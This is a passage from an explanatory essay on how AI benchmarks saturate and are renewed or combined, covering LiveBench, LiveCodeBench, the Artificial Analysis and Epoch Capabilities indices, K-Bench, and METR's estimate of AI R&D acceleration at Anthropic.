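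Age and size predicted saturation most consistently. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend alone was too weak to rule out chance, but age still predicted saturation when the researchers analysed all the factors together. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated. Multiple-choice tests were no more saturated than tests with open answers. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age.

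Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and they conclude that makers should not rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, a 95% interval for the true share would run from about 7% to 93%, so the sample could easily miss a large difference. The comparison also uses scores from one moment, so it does not measure how fast each benchmark became saturated.

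Private items would still have a purpose even if the result were firm. Models that really improve will eventually reach the top of any fixed test, private or not. Secrecy is meant to ensure that they get there by ability rather than memory, and the saturation index doesn't distinguish between the two. It also doesn't show whether models have reached a ceiling or just have similar scores. LiveBench, which regularly replaces its questions, had an index of 0.99 although its best models scored only about 79%.

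Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger tests, published uncertainty, regular renewal of test items, and rules set in advance for when to retire a benchmark. OpenAI mentions no such retirement rule for SWE-bench Verified, which remained in use until OpenAI, which had its own models on the leaderboard, decided to stop using it.

### The Benchmark Health Index

A single index could help evaluators decide which benchmarks to keep. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 158 benchmarks three marks between 0 and 1, based on scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between January 2025 and April 2026.

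Discrimination measures how well the benchmark separates models. It combines the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range with the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the scores. Headroom is mostly the distance between the average score and 100%, with stronger models counting for more in the average. One fifth of this mark comes from projecting the trend in scores 30 days ahead. Use depends on how many models have a published score on the benchmark, again with more weight for stronger ones. To avoid circular reasoning, the researchers judge each model's strength by its results on the other benchmarks. The index is then

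0.326 × discrimination + 0.357 × headroom + 0.316 × use.

The weights come from a statistical procedure that favours marks that vary widely and overlap little with the others. These are some of the results, including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and the school mathematics test GSM8K:

| Benchmark | Discrimination | Headroom | Use | Index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
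| Humanity's Last Exam | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 1 |
| SWE-bench | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 44 |
| GSM8K | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 140 |

The index handles old tests like GSM8K well, where nearly every model now scores near the top. But it ranked SWE-bench ninth using data that ran to April 2026, two months after OpenAI had abandoned SWE-bench Verified. The ranking does not list Verified separately, though 57 of the models had reported a SWE-bench score. Popularity contributes 0.23 of SWE-bench's score of 0.53.

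Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their index cannot replace close study of an individual benchmark. The index uses only published scores, so faulty items can improve a benchmark's rating. An item that no model can pass counts as headroom, and if some models have memorized more answers than others, the wider spread of scores counts as discrimination. SWE-bench's headroom of 0.28 means models were failing a little over a quarter of the items. If most of those scores came from the Verified version, the 16.4% of items that OpenAI's engineers had found faulty could account for more than half of that headroom.

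## Replacing the questions: LiveBench and the Artificial Analysis index

Akhtar and colleagues recommended that benchmark makers renew their questions regularly. White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) had already designed *LiveBench* that way. It covers mathematics, coding, reasoning, language, data analysis and following instructions. Many of its tasks use material too recent for most models to have trained on. For example, a model may have to correct typos that software has inserted into the summary of a new scientific paper, put the shuffled plot of a recent film back in order, or rewrite a Guardian news article within a word limit. Other tasks are harder versions of older tests.

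LiveBench uses software to score every answer against a known correct one. White and colleagues avoid using language models as judges because they tend to favour their own answers. Two GPT-4 models, for example, did much better on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4 is the judge, than on LiveBench. But automatic scoring rules out many useful tasks, such as writing a travel guide. In LiveBench's writing tasks, the software checks only whether the model followed the instructions, so a dull summary of the right length can get full marks.

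The LiveBench team planned to replace about a sixth of the questions each month, which would refresh the whole benchmark roughly every six months. They replace the oldest and easiest tasks first and wait a month before publishing the new questions, so about a sixth of the test is private at any time. The rest is public, along with the code and the models' answers.

### How stable the rankings are

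White and colleagues compared the model rankings before and after each of two updates. The rank correlation was above 0.997 both times, where 1 would mean an identical order. The average score of models present throughout fell by about 1.2% because the questions had got harder.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because each comparison was between two tests that shared about 90% of their questions. The first update added 90 questions to the original 910, and the second replaced 132 of the resulting 1,000. The 40 models in the paper also ranged from very small ones to the best available, and models that far apart are easy to rank. Ranking the models on the new questions alone would have been a stricter check.

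Small drops in score can also add up. If every two updates took 1.2 points off an unchanged model's score, a year of monthly updates would take off about 7. The team can correct for this by running older models on the new questions. To limit the work, though, it keeps only 40 to 50 models on the leaderboard, usually about two versions from each family. Once a model leaves the leaderboard, it may never be tested on later questions.

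LiveBench was still in use in 2026. *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, collected LiveBench results for 58 models on 21 datasets in seven categories, up from six in 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview led the original LiveBench paper with 64.7%, and the best models in Akhtar and colleagues' study scored about 79%. The questions had changed in between, so the roughly 14-point difference can't be read as a gain of that size. Epoch AI notes that each LiveBench release has a fixed set of tasks, so models can be compared fairly within a release.

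### Keeping old questions and dating them

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) deals with contamination without discarding questions. It contains 511 problems from three programming contest websites, each labelled with the date of its contest. An evaluator can therefore limit a test to problems published after the model's training data ends. If the developer has not disclosed that date, the evaluator uses the model's release date instead.

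A 33-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek solved about 60% of the problems that the site LeetCode published in May 2023, but almost none of those from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. LeetCode supplied only about 18 problems a month, so each monthly score has a standard error of around 12 points. A fall of 60 points is still far too large to be due to chance.

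Contamination is by far the best explanation for DeepSeek's fall on LeetCode problems in September. Harder problems would probably have lowered other models' scores too, but other models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3, showed no such fall. Scores on problems from another site, AtCoder, also stayed fairly steady, and DeepSeek's researchers had acknowledged that LeetCode problems might have been in their training data. Codestral, a model from Mistral, fell from 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 to 28.3% on later ones, a much smaller drop that somewhat harder problems could also explain.

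Jain and colleagues therefore ranked models only on the 349 problems published since September 2023. This makes the comparison fair but leaves out a third of the test. A comparison across several years would leave out more, because the evaluator can use only problems newer than the newest model's training data, and would have to run the old models on those problems too. The method also depends on a steady supply of new problems. In July 2026 the latest public release of the main problem set was still the sixth, according to systems-analysis.ru. A model trained on data newer than the last problem in that release cannot be tested cleanly on it.

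### Nine tests in one number

Artificial Analysis replaces whole benchmarks in its Intelligence Index, a composite index that combines scores on several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5.0 on 27 October with four categories, each worth 25% of the total.

| Category | Benchmark | Items | Runs per item | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 91 | 1 | 15% | Yes |
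| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 657 | 1 | 5% | Yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf (questions about long documents) | 100 | 5 | 5% | No |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real projects) | 132 | 3 | 15% | Yes |
| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 66 | 3 | 10% | No |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 70 | 3 | 15% | No |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics research problems) | 40 | 5 | 10% | Yes |
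| General | AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 3,000 | 1 | 15% | Yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond (very hard academic questions) | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | No |

The five private benchmarks make up 60% of the index, the first time private benchmarks have had a majority. Artificial Analysis publishes sample sets for AA-Briefcase and AA-Omniscience, so outsiders can at least see what some of the private items look like. It also publishes its settings and many of its prompts.

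Most of the scores are percentages, but AA-Briefcase produces a rating from head-to-head comparisons, much like Arena's. According to Artificial Analysis, the index converts this rating as follows, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 1:

(rating − 500)/2000.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest rating, 1812, which becomes 0.656 and contributes 9.8 points to its total.

Each question in the small tests has a large effect on the index. One CritPt problem is worth 0.25 points, as much as 25 questions from HLE-Diamond. If the items are a sample of similar tasks, eight of the nine benchmarks (all but AA-Briefcase) together give the index a standard error of up to about 1.5 points. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 58, one point ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which is too small a lead to show which model is better at this kind of work. Opus 5.5 came first on three benchmarks and five other models shared the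 remaining six, so different weights could easily have changed the order at the top.

A single model's total can also vary widely with its effort setting. Opus 5.5 scores 58 at its highest setting and 35 at its lowest, which costs about a tenth as much per task.

### Nine versions in eleven months

The index has existed since January 2024, and one version, 2.1, lasted a single day in August 2025. Between January and November 2026 Artificial Analysis published nine versions, counting small revisions. These were the main changes:

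| Version | Month in 2026 | Added or upgraded | Removed or replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | January | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 |
| 4.1 | June | GDPval-AA v2, Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom |
| 4.2 | September | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3 | September | AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench 4.0 | τ³-Banking, Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
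| 5.0 | October | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, CritPt v2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam |

VentureBeat reported that the three tests removed in January had long featured in AI companies' marketing. By October, none of the ten benchmarks in January's version remained in its original form. Artificial Analysis explained in September that it had held back updates to keep the index stable while companies launched major models, but that models were now improving too quickly for it to wait. It dropped GPQA Diamond because the test was saturated.

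*Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* reports that GPT-5.2 had the top score under version 4.0, with 51. In July, Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5 first under version 4.1, with 60. In October, the top score under version 5.0 was 58. Plotting these scores on one chart would make it look as if the best models improved for six months and then got slightly worse.

### Why a score can fall when the model has not changed

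Suppose an index averages two tests, and a model scores 90% on one and 30% on the other, for an index score of 60. The makers then replace the easier test with a harder one, on which the model scores 50%. The same model's index score falls to 40 solely because the tests changed.

A newer model, D, is then released and scores 50 on the new version. The older model, A, scored 40 on that version, so D is 10 points better on the same tests. If A had been run only on the original version, where it scored 60, D would have looked worse than A.

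Expressing D's result on the old scale takes more than one such model. Suppose the makers ran three:

| Model | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 40 |
| B | 50 | 25 |
| C | 70 | 55 |
| D | Not run | 50 |

With only A to go on, the obvious correction is to add 20 points to every new score, which would give D 70 on the old scale. But B lost 25 points and C lost 15. All three fit the line

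new score = 1.5 × old score − 50,

which puts D at 66.7. The real improvement from A to D is therefore about 7 points on the old scale or 10 on the new one.

This conversion cannot hold for much weaker models, because a model with 30 on the old version would get −5 on the new one, which is impossible. Real models also would not fit a line perfectly. If the new version tests different abilities, two models with the same old score may get very different new ones, and no formula can convert one scale into the other.

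Something similar happened in October, when the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader under version 4.3 but 12 points behind under version 5.0. The top open model on the new version was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had not yet released its weights. Other gaps also grew. Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its lowest and highest effort settings were 20 points apart under version 4.3 and 29 under version 5.0.

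The new mix of tasks and their greater difficulty are more likely reasons for the wider gap than memorised answers, although version 5.0 does rely more on private items. The gap was widest on two public tests, HLE-Diamond (37% for Kimi against 68% for the leader) and Terminal-Bench-Science (34% against 63%), and Kimi had the highest score of all on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public. Either way, the wider gap does not mean that open models fell 9 points further behind during October.

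Selecting items can have the same effect, as in the hard subset of CritPt. The full benchmark has 70 problems, and the subset leaves out 30 that seven leading models had solved on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra scores 72% on the remaining 40. If it also solves the other 30 every time, its score on the full benchmark is (30 + 0.72 × 40)/70, or 84%.

### Which models move to the new version

When only the scoring has changed, Artificial Analysis can carry a model over to a new version of its index by regrading the model's saved answers. In September it raised the time limit for programs in the SciCode test from 60 seconds to 300, because slow but correct code had been failing, and regraded the results. In November it regraded every model on CritPt v2, which produced version 5.0.1.

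These changes can also affect scores. In August, Artificial Analysis replaced the language models that grade three of its tests and updated one other test. It reported that most models' scores moved by less than a point and the same models stayed on top, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. It moved all its published scores to the revised version, so old and new grades were not mixed. Some of these changes are unavoidable. Earlier in 2026, Artificial Analysis had to change graders because Google withdrew two Gemini models.

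Replacing a benchmark's questions means running models again, which costs money and is possible only while the models are available. When Artificial Analysis replaced AA-Omniscience with version 1.1, it compared models' scores on both versions. Scores fell by 2 points on average, but the median fall was 0.6. A few models must therefore have lost much more than the rest, which a single correction for all models would have hidden.

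A model drops out of the series if Artificial Analysis does not retest it. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher who maintains an online gallery of language models, lists the scores from versions 4.3.2 and 5.0 separately. The gallery shows "N/A" for any model without a published 5.0 total, even if it has a 4.3.2 score. Some of the totals in the gallery are estimates that Artificial Analysis published before finishing its own tests. Keeping the versions separate is the right policy for anyone copying these scores.

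Artificial Analysis recognised that its main index does not suit long-term comparisons, and launched a separate Progress Index on the same day as version 5.0. The Progress Index links tests statistically, which puts models released years apart on one scale.

### Private conversations, public scores

LiveBench publishes its private questions after a month. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026), which tests how chatbots handle high-risk conversations about mental health, keeps its questions private indefinitely. Vowels and colleagues worry that developers could train models on the exact cases without making the models any safer with real people.

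K-Bench uses 200 fictional patient profiles. They cover suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse, and some describe patients who are not at risk. GPT-4o plays the patient in a conversation of up to 20 turns with the model under test, and another copy of GPT-4o then scores the conversation on 47 criteria. The leaderboard covers 33 models under various prompts and reasoning settings, for a total of 125 combinations.

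Vowels and colleagues publish their methods, the details of each combination and its scores. They withhold the patients' instructions, the full wording of the criteria, the judge's instructions and the conversations. This is what an outsider can check:

| Question | Can an outsider check? |
|---|---|
| Which model, type of prompt and reasoning setting produced a score? | Yes |
| Does the ranking follow from the published scores? | Yes |
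| Do other conversations lead to the same finding? | Yes, by writing new cases and a new scoring guide |
| Would the same test give the same score again? | No |
| Did a low score come from bad advice, a cut-off reply or an error by the judge? | No |
| Are any of the cases unrealistic or unfair? | No |

Outsiders can try to replicate K-Bench's findings but cannot reproduce its scores, as those terms are used for other benchmarks. Models differed most in how well they explored a patient's risk, with scores from 22.1 to 93.1, but outsiders cannot read any conversation in which a model did this badly.

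Readers must therefore rely on the team's own check of the judge. Six clinicians rated 151 conversations, with at least three ratings for each, and the team combined these ratings into a consensus. The judge matched the consensus on 94.2% of the items compared, while pairs of clinicians agreed 89.4% of the time. Vowels and colleagues take this to mean the judge was more consistent than the clinicians.

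The two percentages are not directly comparable, because a consensus removes some of the individual clinicians' errors. If each question has two possible answers and each clinician independently gets 94.4% of them right, two clinicians will both be right or both be wrong, and so agree, 0.944² + 0.056² = 89.4% of the time. By this rough calculation, the judge is about as accurate as one clinician. That is still a good result, but the 94.2% covers all 151 conversations, apparently including some that the team used to refine the judge's instructions, so agreement on new conversations could be lower.

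Outsiders also cannot tell whether GPT-4o, the judge, favours OpenAI's models. GPT-5.5, another OpenAI model, had the highest overall score, while Claude Fable 5 did best on the measure that concentrates on risk. To check for favouritism, a researcher would need to compare GPT-4o's ratings with the clinicians' for each developer's models. The team could publish that comparison without revealing any patient profiles.

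Keeping test cases secret does not stop scores from approaching the ceiling, as Akhtar and colleagues' study suggested. K-Bench's overall scores already range from 81.19 to 98.96, and the top combinations are 0.01 points apart. Vowels and colleagues intend to add harder cases regularly, which will change the test. They could publish each case once they stop using it, as LiveBench does with its questions, so that outsiders could check the old scores.

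K-Bench's scores may stop being comparable over time even earlier, because OpenAI will soon retire the main snapshots of GPT-4o, which serves as both the patient and the judge. If the team has to replace it, the new patient will hold different conversations and the new judge may grade them differently, even with the same 200 profiles. To connect the old and new scores, the team would need to test some of the same models with both the old and new patient and judge before the shutdown.

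## Many benchmarks on one scale: the Epoch Capabilities Index

Whenever Artificial Analysis replaces a test in its main index, it has to run older models again to compare them with newer ones. Epoch AI avoids much of this work in its own composite index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It keeps old results, even on tests that the best models have already saturated, and uses models with scores on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is. According to Epoch AI, the index combines 41 benchmarks and its code is public.

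Suppose model A has taken only an easy test and model C only a hard one, and both scored 50%. Model B took both tests, scoring 88% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. B's scores show how much the tests differ in difficulty, and therefore roughly how much better C is than A, although A and C have no test in common.

This reasoning comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI uses the following formula:

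expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty, both on the same scale. The slope α controls how quickly scores rise as capability increases. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%.

If both tests in the example have a slope of 0.1, B's 88% on the easy test means its capability is 20 points above that test's difficulty, because σ(0.1 × 20) = 0.88. Its 27% on the hard test means its capability is 10 points below that test's difficulty. The hard test is therefore 30 points more difficult, and C is 30 points more capable than A. In practice the slopes are unknown, so the software estimates them together with the capabilities and difficulties, which requires many overlapping results.

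Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, which asks models to write machine learning programs, has a slope of 0.08. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. For a model with a capability of 150, the expected scores are

WeirdML: σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.368) ≈ 59%

ARC-AGI: σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.966) ≈ 72%.

| Capability | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
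|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A steep benchmark separates models close to its difficulty well, but it saturates sooner. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. At that pace, the best models would go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI in under a year, and on WeirdML in two and a half years.

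### The 2025 paper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Google DeepMind funded and two of its researchers co-wrote, applied the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Testing every model on every benchmark would have produced 6,802 scores, so about four fifths were missing. The team excluded models with three or fewer scores, then used software to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that brought the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The fitting took a few seconds and did not use release dates or computing power, so a rise in capability over time could not come from an assumption that newer models are better.

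Benchmark scores alone do not determine the scale. If every capability and difficulty went up by 10, the difference C − D would stay the same, and so would every expected score. Doubling all the capabilities and difficulties and halving the slopes would also leave the expected scores unchanged. The researchers therefore set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an old benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 had an estimated capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 had 2.65.

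The predictions explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81% for those with more than 40. That is a decent fit for a model with one number per AI system. But the researchers had fitted the formula to these same scores, so it would probably predict new scores somewhat less well. They also think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, where few models had yet done well.

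Among models that set a record when they came out, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. One year's rise is about the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On the index's present scale, where 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5, the rate is roughly 13 points a year.

The researchers also tested how soon the method would detect a sudden acceleration in progress, such as AI systems might cause by automating AI research. They simulated benchmark scores with the pace of progress doubling partway through, fitted a line with one bend to the estimated capabilities, and compared the slopes on either side. With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two to three months if all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time. Raising it from half the usual level to four times that level made detection take about four times as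 long.

The method was much less reliable in simulations without any acceleration, where it still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average and up to 54% in the worst conditions. If the pace doubled in 10 of 100 periods and the method caught all 10, it would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than one alarm in four would be real. The researchers recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate, which seems right.

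On the real data, the slope of the line increased in April 2024 from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the researchers' threshold of 2. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in the index starting in the same month and links it to the rise of reasoning models.

### The Bayesian version

The paper calculated error bars by moving one model's estimated capability until the overall fit became 5% worse. These bars indicate roughly how tightly the data constrain the estimate, but they don't correspond to a probability. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) changes the method because the new version has better-justified uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

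The Bayesian version allows a very wide range of values for each capability and difficulty, then estimates which combinations are plausible given the benchmark scores. It normally draws 4,000 of these combinations. A model's published score is its average capability across them, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th percentile to the 95th. To compare two models, a researcher can count how many combinations give one a higher capability than the other. This accounts for errors the two estimates share, which comparing their separate intervals would miss.

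A model now needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after normalisation, to get an index score. Once it qualifies, all its other scores count too. A model with ten scores, seven of them above 90%, would have only three informative scores, too few to qualify. Epoch AI therefore has to keep finding harder benchmarks as models improve.

Each benchmark also has its own noise level, s. If the expected score is p, the standard deviation of actual scores around it is

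2s√(p(1 − p)).

When s is 10 percentage points, scores typically differ from p by 10 points if p is 50%, by 6 if it is 90%, and by 2 if it is 99%. If a benchmark's scores are often far from what a model's other results suggest, the fit gives the benchmark a larger s, and its scores have less influence on the index.

The scale now has two fixed points, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These two models have no error bars, because every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Uncertainty about the distance between the two appears in the intervals of other models, especially those far above them. If new data showed that the gap between the two was 5% larger than first estimated, and nothing else changed, they would stay at 130 and 150, but a model at 174 would drop to about 172.

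The formula never predicts exactly 100%, so the software records perfect scores as 99.9%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, a model expected to score 99.9% is 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while one expected to score 99% is 22 points above. The choice of limit can therefore have a large effect, and Tim H (2026) reports in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that it does affect the new index. One remedy would be to set the limit according to the number of items, since 500 correct answers out of 500 are stronger evidence than 30 out of 30.

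### Why an old model's score can change

Epoch AI warns that a model's value may shift slightly even if nobody has retested it. In the example with three models, suppose someone finds an error in the harness, and correcting it lowers B's score on the hard test from 27% to 20%. B is now 14 points below the hard test's difficulty instead of 10, so the hard test is 34 points more difficult than the easy one. C's lead over A grows from 30 points to 34, although neither model's results have changed.

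New results on a hard benchmark can instead lower the scores of older models that had solved some of its items. This may happen if the benchmark looked extremely difficult because only a few models had tried it, and later results reduce its estimated difficulty.

A plot of the index over time should therefore take all its values from the same edition. Epoch AI used an older edition, with 147 models and 39 benchmarks, to show what the numbers mean. In that edition, GPT-5 scored 150 and had solved 87% of a mock AIME mathematics exam and 25% of FrontierMath. The March 2023 snapshot of GPT-4 scored 125.7 and had solved 1% of the mock exam. LLaMA-65B scored 111.7 and Falcon-40B scored 104.4, which supports the people who doubted the Open LLM Leaderboard when it ranked Falcon higher.

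### Scores in late 2026

In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee ranks GPT-6 Astra first with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. On 11 November 2026, the newsletter *The Epoch Brief* reported a new record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. It listed the previous record as 169 for GPT-6 Astra, which had earlier scored 166. New results or the change of method could explain the three-point difference. Within a week, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tied with Fable 5.2.

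These scores are above the earlier trend. Extending the 2025 paper's line to November 2026 gives about 166 on the current scale, or about 170 using the top of its interval for the growth rate. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. A rise from 154 to 174 is 20 points in a year, 1.4 times the previous pace of 14 points a year. This estimate is rough because it uses only two end points, which come from different editions of the index.

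### Anthropic's version and METR's assessment

Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, called AECI. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on one of the reports (system cards) that Anthropic publishes with its models, AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic combines these with Epoch AI's public data, but few results connect the two parts, so readers cannot compare AECI values with Epoch AI's.

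Outsiders cannot recalculate AECI because they don't have the internal benchmarks or the scores. Anthropic published the AECI values only as points on a plot, so Barry had to read them off the plot for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*.

METR was able to see much more. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the estimates that METR drew from AECI:

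| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range under other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Each figure is the slope of a line through recent models divided by the slope of a line through earlier ones. A slope over a single year depends heavily on the last few models. For example, if the earlier pace was 14 points a year and the recent pace was 26.6, the ratio is 1.9. If the recent line simply connected the year's first and last models, and the last model's score was 3 points too high, the true ratio would be 1.7.

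METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated the capability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the company's later gains. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because they don't have the individual scores.

Unreleased models also affect the result. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier system card, to about 1.9. Including them is reasonable because a company makes progress between releases, but nobody outside the company can test them.

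The index can show only that progress has sped up, not why. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but calls this judgement very uncertain. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

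Two versions of an Anthropic report show why such access is valuable. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public wording was accurate about the central estimate but gave readers little idea of how close the company was to its threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

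METR later published results that rely on public models instead. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also find fast progress and add that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

### One number for many abilities

The formula treats capability as a single quantity, which is a simplification. In the 2025 paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models scored higher than predicted and several Claude models scored lower. A separate Epoch AI analysis of nearly the same data found that two dimensions explain most of the differences in scores. The first is close to the index, and Epoch AI calls the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weak vision and mathematics.

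A single benchmark can be misleading. Two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B and Llama 2-13B, each solved about a third of GSM8K, a school mathematics test, but the older edition of Epoch AI's index gave Qwen 84.5 and Llama 105.4. Qwen's developers may have trained their model on far more mathematics, or on problems very similar to those in the test. The index reduces such effects by combining many benchmarks, but Epoch AI acknowledges that a highly specialised model may score low even if it is excellent in its own field.

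Epoch AI also publishes separate values for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, according to Lee, while Fable 5.1 scored 167 for software. A mathematics value of 170 means the model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with an overall value of 170.

More dimensions would describe models better but require more data. A four-axis variant from 2026 has separate scales for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, work with tools and older question-answering tests. It predicted held-out scores better than a single scale did. But only 6% of its table of results was filled, and it needed two added assumptions before repeated runs produced consistent axes. One was that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. That may well be true, but assuming it makes the variant less suitable for measuring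 whether models are improving.

The choice of abilities can also affect the apparent pace of progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress sped up on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived, and that the trend was two to three times as steep for reasoning models as for others. All three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models to improve. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a modest change could have gone unnoticed. Still, there is good evidence of faster progress only for the kinds of work that most of the benchmarks cover.

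Leading models can differ in ways the index does not show. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra's average score was 17 points below Fable 5.2's, although the two are roughly level on the index.

### Whether equal steps are equal gains

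Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. However, this spacing depends on the assumption that all benchmarks follow the same S-shaped logistic curve, differing only in slope and position. Suppose three models score 130, 150 and 170. Squaring these values and dividing by 100 gives 169, 225 and 289. The order is the same, but the two equal steps have become 56 and 64, so progress seems to be speeding up. Without that assumption, if each benchmark's curve could have any shape, both scales would fit the benchmark scores equally well.

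Human test scores have the same limitation. A pupil who moves from the 50th to the 60th percentile in mathematics has not necessarily learned as much as one who moves from the 85th to the 95th. Likewise, the steps on an IQ scale are equal only because the scale's makers defined them that way.

*Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that a model can raise its score only by doing better on benchmarks that other models find difficult, so steady AI progress is more likely to appear as a straight line on the index than on a measure based on task length. This is a sensible argument for using the index as a guide to the general pace of progress, but it does not establish that each point represents an equal gain in capability. Epoch AI also accepts that other things people care about may not rise in step with the index. At the index's launch, 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling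 of METR's time horizon, the length of tasks that models can complete. By that conversion, a steady gain of 14 points a year would mean about a sevenfold increase in task length every year.

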